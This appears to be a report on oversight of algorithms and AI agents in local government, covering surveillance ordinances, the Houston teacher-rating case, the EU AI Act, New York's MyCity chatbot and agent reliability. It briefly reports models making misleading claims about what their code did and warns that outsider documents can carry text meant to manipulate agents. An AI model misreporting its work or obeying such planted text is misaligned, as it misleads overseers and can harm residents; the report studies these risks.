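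If a city ignores its ordinance, residents may have to sue, and winning may not stop the system. In 2022 Detroit expanded its use of ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to locate gunfire. Its ordinance required the city to publish a report 14 days before public meetings on the contract, but the city published it late. The city's lawyer argued that the council could have had "complete disregard" for the ordinance and still approved the contract, according to BridgeDetroit. In October 2025, when the $7 million contract had less than nine months left, a state appeals court disagreed and held that the city had not met its own requirements (Swartzle, 2025). But the court also wrote that it was "not at all clear there is any remedy", BridgeDetroit reports, and left that question to a lower court.

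Surveillance oversight ordinances sometimes stop a purchase. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, reports that police in Somerville, Massachusetts, withdrew requests for plate readers and video-analysis software after councillors objected. An ordinance works best when the department cannot use the technology until the council votes and when someone has time to check what the department submits.

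### Public registers

A register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with a description of each. The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 and accepts entries from every level of government, including cities, but publishing in it was voluntary when it opened. Britain's standard form for describing algorithmic tools became compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but not for local councils, so the councils that used risk-based verification would not have had to fill it in.

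In both schemes, agencies write their own entries, so an entry can describe a tool's purpose and data without independent evidence that the tool outperforms the existing process. Agencies also cannot list systems that they do not recognise as algorithms or do not know they have. Rotterdam's register, for example, left out many of the algorithms that the city's auditors considered potentially risky.

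A register is still a useful starting point, because residents can't request documents about a system they have never heard of. It would be more useful if each entry gave the date of the last test, the error rates and, for a system no longer in use, why it ended.

### Records requests and the press

Journalists can publicise a fault quickly, but first they need documents. Only Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its model, and The Markup had similar trouble getting documents from police departments that used PredPol. Todd Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* describes requests by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, for information about Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product. Many agencies never replied. Some released contracts that required testing but withheld the results, calling them proprietary or confidential.

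Vendors of police technology also use nondisclosure agreements to avoid scrutiny. A Lawfare review of 14 local surveillance laws found them promising but recommended that cities do more to prevent this.

Officials often respond to press coverage, although the press cannot order them to stop using a system. Critical coverage contributed to many of the cancellations that Redden and colleagues documented. But journalists can cover only a few systems, and a resident who loses a benefit cannot wait years for an article.

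### Panels of affected people

People who have been through a welfare or child-protection investigation may notice problems that officials miss, and a city can consult them before it builds a system. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised its objections a year before the pilot but could only advise the city.

Pandey and Saxena argue that governments tend to record public input in ways that do not restrict what the governments can do. They studied 22 documents from Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. Allegheny County counted six meetings about its screening tool as community engagement, but the outside participants named in its evaluation were mostly professionals, such as service providers and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no record in any of the documents of families taking part. The county later dismissed parents' objections to the tool, which supports the argument. However, official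 documents are a poor guide to what people said in a meeting or whether it changed an official's mind.

Oakland, California, gives its panel a stronger position by requiring the city council to consider the Privacy Advisory Commission's recommendation before approving surveillance technology. But the commission has nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents it requested. A panel needs a deadline for officials to answer it and access to someone who can check their answers.

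### The Houston teachers' case

Courts can compel both disclosure and a stop. The clearest example involves Houston's school district, which from 2011 to 2015 rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a system licensed from the software company SAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the case.

The software compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. It then divided the result by its standard error to allow for chance. Teachers below −2 on this index got the lowest of five ratings. Suppose a teacher's students fall 3 points short of average growth. With a standard error of 1.4 the index is −2.1, the lowest rating, but with a standard error of 1.6 it is −1.9, one rating higher. (These numbers are invented.)

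Teachers could lose their jobs because of the ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of those it rated ineffective, and it told some teachers that it was ending their contracts because of low scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal it even to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had much better access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also refused to correct individual errors promptly, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis and the rerun could change other teachers' scores.

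A teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. Their strongest argument was procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is legally entitled to, such as a job under contract. The court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. Their samples had been destroyed and could not be retested, which an appeals court ruled unfair. The Houston court reasoned that teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check their scores. It did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but wrote that if a method must stay secret, the remedy is to overturn the policy that relies on it.

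The teachers lost their other three claims. The court held that the system was not unconstitutionally vague and did not violate equal protection. It also rejected the claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal results. A public body could therefore lawfully use a poor-quality score if the people affected could check it.

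The May 2017 ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial, but the district settled that October. It agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal, Education Week (2017) reports. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

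The court's reasoning should help people whose benefits an algorithm cuts, but it may not help someone whom a score only selects for investigation, because that person has not yet lost a job or a payment. Sending police patrols to an area that an algorithm has marked on a map is even less like the loss the court considered.

### The EU AI Act and American state rules

Due process applies after a government threatens to take something away. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead imposes duties before and during use. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including systems with which public authorities assess who is entitled to benefits, so a model like Smart Check would probably qualify. A public deployer of such a system must:

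- assign oversight to people who have the training and authority to do it
- keep the system's automatic logs, if it controls them, for at least six months
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights
- assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including who could be harmed and how they can complain
- register its use in an EU database, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

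The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses most relevant to local government. For systems already in use by December 2027, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. The 2030 date appears in a paragraph about systems already in use, so a city that launches a new model in 2028 should assume that it must comply at once, although Cooley, a law firm, presents 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general.

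Under the same amendments, deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support their learning. Deployers may also now use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A city could therefore test directly whether a score treats ethnic groups differently, instead of relying on nationality as Amsterdam did, though the law does not require it to do so.

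Some of the remaining duties may also achieve less than intended. People often fail to catch a model's errors even when they have authority to overrule it. Six months is a short time to keep logs, given that the public took 20 months to learn of Pittsburgh's crime-forecasting pilot. A city would be wise to keep them for several years. Each member state decides to what extent its authorities can be fined.

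The United States has no equivalent law for local governments, but some states set narrower rules. Since 2019 Idaho has required public access to the data and records behind risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, which rules out the kind of secrecy in the Houston case. California prohibits local police from sharing plate-reader data with federal or out-of-state agencies. The Almanac reports that police in Menlo Park mistakenly gave access to departments in Texas and Illinois. The Menlo Park department had approved their requests before it had any cameras and forgot to revoke the access.

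### Whether openness makes systems better

Many of these checks rely on disclosure. The cases suggest that disclosure makes faults easier to find, but they don't establish that it improves systems, as supporters of these checks often assume. Rotterdam and Amsterdam were unusually open, received unusually detailed criticism and dropped their models. Allegheny County published its tool's inputs and later changed the model several times, but it is hard to tell how many of the changes were due to outside criticism.

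Voluntary disclosure can also make the cities that publish their models look worse than those that don't. Suppose 20 cities use equally flawed models and 4 publish theirs. Journalists find the flaws in those 4, and officials in the other 16 learn that secrecy is safer. Requiring every city to publish would remove most of that disadvantage.

San José's 2023 report on gunshot detection is a small example of useful disclosure. The report, reproduced by the San Francisco Controller's Office, classifies each alert. From late February to early July, 42 of 129 alerts (33 percent) were false, compared with 9 of 141 (6 percent) in the rest of the year. The figures do not show why the rate fell, and publication may have had nothing to do with it. But San José's councillors can see the change, whereas San Francisco's equivalent report gives only the number of alerts.

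If disclosure mainly leads cities to abandon systems, whether that is good depends on what replaces them. In Flint, the replacement was much worse. A city that publishes a model's error rate should also publish the error rate of its existing process, so that residents compare the model with that process rather than with an error-free standard.

### What people are owed after a system ends

Governments rarely review past decisions when they drop a system. The Houston teachers asked the court to stop the use of the scores and did not seek money, so the case did not test what the district owed to teachers who had already left. Governments that have paid have usually done so after a long dispute. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle claims by people wrongly accused of fraud through its unemployment system, about seven years after the worst of the errors. The Dutch government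 promised at least €30,000 to each parent harmed in its childcare benefits scandal.

At a minimum, a government should tell people that it scored them, what it used the score for and how to challenge any resulting decision. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor quoted by Feathers, argues that when the state takes away something people are entitled to, "at the very least, they should tell us why". The government should also remove the scores from files that officials still use, since an old score can influence new decisions. But deleting every copy would destroy evidence people need for a claim. A sealed archive, open only to the people scored, their lawyers and auditors, would avoid both problems.

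The next step is to deal with past decisions. If the hypothetical county drops its model after three years, it will have flagged 3,000 files and found errors in 600. It can write to everyone cheaply, but reopening the 600 files at three hours each would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person. It should start with people who lost their whole benefit or are still repaying a debt.

Redress is difficult when a biased model selected someone whose claim did contain an error. Cancelling the debt would be unfair to people who had to repay money for the same kind of error after a random check, but leaving it untouched would ignore that others with the same error escaped investigation because of who they were. A reasonable compromise is to correct the amount, drop any penalty added to it and compensate people for unjustified intrusions such as home searches. The 2,400 people in whose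 claims investigators found no error are owed at least an apology, and more if the investigation delayed their payments.

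## What the cases imply for AI agents in local government

Most of the systems in the earlier cases produced a number and left an official to decide what to do with it. Cities are now adopting software built on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read and write ordinary language. A chatbot uses such a model to answer questions, such as how to fill out a permit application. An AI agent uses one to carry out a task in several steps with software tools and accounts, so it could also submit the application.

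### What is running in 2026

Chatbots and AI search are in everyday use, but many accounts of AI agents in government describe trials or plans. New York City must publish a yearly list of tools that use machine learning or prediction to make or support decisions affecting the public. According to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026), the 2025 list has 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, and the list is not limited to agents.

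The examples below come from four sources. *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks* (Donnelly, 2026) describes New York's app for non-emergency city services, and *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) covers chatbots connected to city maps. The traffic examples are from PAS QuickNotes, a briefing series for planners, and the state examples are from *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers.

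| Use | Government | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI search in the 311 app | New York City | Live |
| Traffic management | Alexandria, Virginia | Live |
| Adaptive traffic signals | Maricopa County, Arizona | Pilot |
| Chatbots that answer questions about places | Several cities | Experiments |
| Agent that helps assign and resolve complaints | Texas Department of Transportation | Pilot |
| Agent that completes transactions for residents | Alaska | Under consideration |

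PAS QuickNotes counts the traffic systems as agents because they adjust signals themselves, although signal control doesn't require a language model. It also describes plan-review software that changes its next step based on what it finds, such as a conflict with a rule. It calls for strong human oversight of these systems because regulatory decisions have legal consequences.

Eight states told NASCIO that they already had some agents in production. NASCIO's report places the "subtle tipping point" where software starts to take small actions, such as filing a help ticket or routing a document for approval. Local governments are still getting guidance on how to prepare. In September, *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption* (Levinson, 2026) reported on a new guide from the Urban Institute, a research organisation.

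### New York's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, a project to put city services on one website. At the launch, Mayor Eric Adams presented the chatbot as an example of how AI could improve city government (City of New York, 2023). It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages.

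Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, a local newsroom, tested New York City's AI chatbot in March 2024. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), its answers wrongly stated that it was legal for employers to take workers' tips, for shops to refuse cash and for landlords to discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York City's AI chatbot*, that the city left the chatbot online. Adams said that staff would fix the problems, and an adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, the online map service. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning also made the chatbot much less useful, because a business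 owner who has to check every answer on the city's website could have started there.

In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it still gave inconsistent answers. When auditors asked about business rubbish disposal, the chatbot said it had no information, but when they asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer. Small changes in wording, even "nyc" instead of "NYC", also changed the results, which could be a particular problem for people who speak English as a second language.

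The technology office claimed the chatbot was more than 95 percent accurate. The auditors recalculated the August 2025 figures using the number of questions people had asked, and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71 percent dissatisfaction, while the office put negative feedback at about 2 percent of all responses. Neither figure is a reliable measure of satisfaction, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating and users who leave none are not necessarily satisfied. None of these figures shows whether business owners got better answers from the chatbot than from searching the website or calling 311.

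A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would end the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable". He said it cost about half a million dollars and listed it as a saving when discussing a $12 billion budget gap, though he acknowledged that cutting it would barely help. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the newsroom's coverage and suggested the cut. The chatbot was offline by 4 February.

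The city withdrew the system 22 months after reporters published its errors. As in several of the risk-score cases, outsiders found the fault, but the city ended the system only when its finances and leadership changed. New York still uses AI. *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (McDonough, 2026) describes a mayor facing calls both to expand and to restrict that use. By October the 311 app had its AI search, which Donnelly found frustrating after a sewer backed up in his building. One resident's bad experience is weak evidence about the new tool, but the city could measure how often residents reach the right service with and without it.

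### When the system acts

The MyCity chatbot only gave advice, which a careful reader might have checked before acting on it. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. If an agent misreads a payslip and stops a benefit, the recipient may miss a rent payment before a caseworker opens the file. If it sends a letter containing someone else's private details, the disclosure cannot be undone.

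Unlike a risk score, which uses a fixed set of recorded facts, an agent may read emails and uploaded documents written by outsiders, and these can contain text designed to manipulate it. NASCIO warns that an agent can be led to expose sensitive data or misuse the systems it can access, and that one bad instruction can spread quickly across several systems.

A vendor can change the underlying model in the middle of a contract, sometimes because its own supplier has done so. This can happen quickly. In the Google research project reported in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used a model called Gemini 3.5 Flash while preparing test questions in the summer. By the time they ran the full test, requests for that model were going to its successor. A city relying on its own tests of the first model would have been using a model it had never tested.

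Finally, staff can start using an agent without buying anything. An employee might allow an existing writing assistant to send emails or update records. NASCIO observes that the tool may stay the same while its responsibilities grow. A city that reviews software only when buying it would miss this change, as some cities missed the AI features that vendors added to software the cities already used.

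### Twenty steps at 98 percent

Suppose the hypothetical county uses an agent to renew benefits. Each renewal takes 20 steps, such as finding the right file, reading a payslip and entering the income. If the agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and a mistake at one step does not affect the chance of a mistake at another, the probability of a renewal with no mistakes is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67.

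About 3,300 of the county's 10,000 renewals would contain at least one mistake. To get 95 percent of renewals entirely right, the agent would need to be about 99.7 percent reliable at each step.

Real errors are rarely independent. With a 2 percent error rate at every step, the share of renewals without a mistake could range from 60 percent, if no renewal contained more than one mistake, to 98 percent, if all the mistakes fell in the same renewals. An agent may also correct its own errors. If it corrected half of them in the example with independent errors, 82 percent of renewals would be right.

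Agents can also do worse than the calculation suggests. If an agent opens the wrong person's file at the first step, all its later work will be wrong, even if it does that work perfectly. A rate of 98 percent on short, separate tasks may not hold in a long one. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that reliable completion drops sharply as tasks get longer, and that consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy on various agent tests.

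Their own test measures consistency on simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The last column below is calculated from the first and shows what that rate would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

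| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The first and last models are less than 7 points apart on a single try but 29 points apart when they have to be right every time. A city that compares products by single-try accuracy could therefore miss a large difference in reliability.

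All four models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. This partly helps a city, since a test can find the kind of form an agent regularly misreads. But residents with that kind of form would face the same failure each time they tried again.

Reliability also depended on settings that a buyer may never see. When GPT-6.2 Astra ran with less reasoning, its score for getting all 16 right fell from 92.4 to 74.3 percent. A vendor could make that change to save money on computing without changing the model's name. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1 to 97.5 percent, but its score on visual questions only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. Mistakes in reading images made up 73 percent of all wrong answers, which matters for agents that read building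 plans or scanned forms.

These scores do not predict how often a city's agent would fail, because the researchers chose questions that some model had got wrong and tested single answers instead of long tasks. Volunteers working alone without tools got about 91 percent right on one version of each question, so the best models beat a typical person on a single try. A county should compare an agent with its clerks, who also make mistakes in 20-step tasks.

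### Asking a language model to build a risk score

A local government without analysts might ask a language model to build a risk score or write the code to test one. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, studied whether language models choose the right thing to predict by asking 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training. The child-welfare task used artificial records based on call screening in Allegheny County.

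The difficulty is that past decisions changed the recorded outcomes. A call screener needs to know how likely it is that someone will report a child again if the county does not investigate now. But the records include families who were investigated and then received help. An invented example shows how this misleads a model:

| | Family type A | Family type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share investigated in the past | 80% | 20% |
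| Reported again after an investigation | 10% | 10% |
| Reported again without an investigation | 40% | 20% |
| Reported again in the records overall | 16% | 18% |

A model trained on all the records would rank type B as riskier. Yet type A families are twice as likely to be reported again if the county sets the report aside. They look safe in the records because the county usually helped them. One solution is to train the model only on families the county did not investigate.

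Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of the request. The shortest described the task and the data. Others explained in plain language how decisions affect outcomes, or spelled out the target, the assumption and the method. A language model scored the 9,240 responses, and an author checked samples by hand. The table gives the share of responses whose code aimed at the right target, with the six older models before the slash and the five newer ones after it.

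| Setting | No guidance | Plain description of the decision | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% / 23% | 51% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% / 2% | 57% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Job training | 20% / 78% | 51% / 99% | 99% / 100% |

The newer models almost always wrote suitable code once the request explained how decisions affect outcomes. Without that explanation, they often mentioned the problem but did not fix it, as in 57 percent of their child-welfare responses. Most of those responses included a warning that the code did not predict what would happen without an investigation, so a careful reader could have caught the error.

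A county can't rely on a model to object when a risk score is a bad idea, since refusals were rare. The researchers excluded responses that didn't produce predictions for individuals, such as refusals to build the tool. When the models had no guidance, this removed 11 of the older models' 180 child-welfare responses and none of the newer models' 150.

Even code that the study counts as correct assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the decision to investigate and the later outcome. That is doubtful in child welfare, because screeners hear things on the phone that never reach the database. When the request specified training only on families the county had not investigated, just 36 percent of the newer models' child-welfare responses included any statement of such an assumption.

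Having a human analyst check an AI agent's work may not be enough. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86 percent of choices about things like what to measure. The study did not run the code or allow follow-up questions, which might have exposed more errors or corrected some. Still, the results suggest dividing the work so that someone who knows the casework writes down what to predict and how past decisions shaped the records, and the model then writes the code.

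### Which requirements carry over

Most of what the risk-score cases required applies to agents as well, but some of it needs a different form.

| Requirement | With an agent |
|---|---|
| A measurable aim, compared with the existing process | Carries over |
| A way for people to contest the result | Carries over, and matters sooner |
| Power to stop the system | Carries over, but staff must also finish or reverse incomplete tasks |
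| Testing before use | Changes from single predictions to whole tasks, repeated several times |
| Human review | Changes from reading a score to approving an action |
| Review at purchase | Changes to review whenever an agent gets new access |
| Notice of model changes | Changes to a new test for each model or setting |
| Records of what happened | Gets easier |
| Enough cases to test | Gets easier where written rules settle the right answer |

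The county could compare an agent with its existing process much as Los Angeles did, where analysts and an algorithm chose boxes separately. Clerks and the agent would process copies of the same applications, and a third person would then compare the results. The agent would not be able to change any real file.

Human review is most useful just before an action that is hard to undo. Suppose the agent handles all 10,000 renewals and proposes to end 300 benefits. Spending half an hour on each of the 300 would take caseworkers 150 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to check every renewal that carefully. The county should also check a random sample of the other 9,700, because the agent may have wrongly reduced a payment or failed to act. As with risk scores, the county should test its reviewers by including some deliberate errors in the cases they check.

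A city can control agents better through access than through purchasing, because an agent without an account can't change a file. NASCIO recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need, using login credentials that expire quickly, limiting how much agents can spend, and requiring human approval for actions such as deleting data or transferring money. Access controls would catch many agents that never went through purchasing, but not an employee who lets an agent use their login, so the city also needs a rule about that and a way to detect it.

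Keeping records is easier with agents because software can log each file they open and each change they make. Los Angeles could not establish how long its officers had spent in the predicted boxes. The log should come from the city's own systems, not from the agent's description of its work. In Zhang and Coston's study, the older models made misleading claims about what their code did in 8.1 percent of their responses to the plain-language requests. For the newer models the figure was 0.15 percent, which would still mean some misleading claims over thousands of tasks.

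A city could use a second model to read the logs and flag unusual actions. That would save staff time, but both models may miss the same mistake. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same variant of a question, so a person still needs to check a sample of the logs.

Small towns may benefit most from easier testing. A town with 500 applications a year would wait many years for enough real cases to detect a small difference between groups. To test an agent that checks whether applications are complete, the town could instead use a language model to help write several thousand artificial applications, and it would know the right answer to each. It could then change only the name or the quality of the English and see whether the result changed, much as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's records. If each run cost 50 cents, 7,000 runs would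 cost $3,500, which several towns could split.

Artificial cases may leave out the unusual situations that cause the most trouble. They also can't establish who will commit fraud or which child is in danger, because no written rule settles those questions. A town would still need a trial on real applications, but a successful test on artificial cases would let it start that trial with more confidence.

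### Loosening human review in stages

A government can also reduce human review gradually. NASCIO advises states to give agents autonomy in small steps, with close human supervision in the early days. Suppose the hypothetical county adopts this plan for its renewal agent:

1. For the first 100 renewals, a caseworker approves every decision before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th renewal, a caseworker reviews the decisions afterwards.
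3. From then on, a caseworker checks a weekly sample.

The plan makes review strictest when the county knows least about how the agent performs. But it leaves the county as the only judge of its own system, so the county could ask its auditor or council to approve each move to a new stage.

If the caseworker found no mistakes in the first 100 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 renewals without a mistake, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent, which would mean mistakes for 60 of the county's 10,000 recipients each year.

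The stages in this plan depend only on the number of renewals. A local government should make them depend on results as well. The county could loosen review only if the agent made fewer serious mistakes than clerks in the same kind of case, and return to the first stage whenever the vendor changed the model. It should also keep full review permanently for some actions, such as ending a benefit, because mistakes there may be discovered only if someone appeals, and some people never do.

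### The case for moving faster

While governments do all this testing, the existing process continues to harm people. Chu (2026) argues in *Between Hype and Reality* that more people than ever are losing essential services because they missed an administrative step, not because they were ineligible. NASCIO points to retirements in the public workforce and growing demand from an ageing population. It cites a survey in which 62 percent of government workers said inefficient processes seriously affected their ability to deliver core services.

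Suppose that 600 eligible people in the hypothetical county lose their benefit each year because of a missing form, and that an agent could prevent half of these losses by spotting the gap and sending a reminder. If the county spent another year testing the agent, 300 people would lose their benefit unnecessarily. Sending 500 unnecessary reminders, by comparison, would do little harm. For an agent that ended benefits, however, the same delay would protect people from wrongful decisions. Deploying an agent quickly is therefore easiest to justify where it helps people get something and staff can easily correct its mistakes.

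*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* compares 30 cases and finds that municipal governments mostly use AI to deliver services, while federal agencies more often use it for surveillance and enforcement. Systems meant to help people can still do harm. New York's chatbot was meant to help business owners, but some of its answers could have led to tenants losing their homes or workers losing their tips.

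Supporters of faster adoption can also fairly argue that the 2023 chatbot is poor evidence about current models. On Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 49.7 percent of question groups correctly all 16 times, while version 5.2 did so for 73.7 percent. Rapid improvement is a better reason to repeat tests often than to skip them, because a newer model can still fail on a city's particular forms.

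Sometimes a simpler tool than a language model is the fastest way to improve a service. About 46 percent of the childcare applications that New Yorkers submitted through MyCity were ineligible, and the Comptroller's auditors recommended a simple check of the child's age and the household's income. The technology office objected that state law reserves eligibility decisions for social services agencies and allows exceptions, such as for children with special needs. The auditors replied that the check could warn applicants without blocking them. A county considering an agent should first try a fixed rule or an ordinary text message, which it could test in weeks and whose mistakes would be easier to find.

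Where an agent does seem better, the county can start quickly on a small scale. A speaker quoted by the National Academies advises organisations to try AI in one part of their work, ask employees for feedback, and then "adopt, refine, or abandon" it. The county could send the agent's reminders to 500 people next month, compare that group with 500 similar people who get the usual letter, and decide after one renewal cycle whether to continue.
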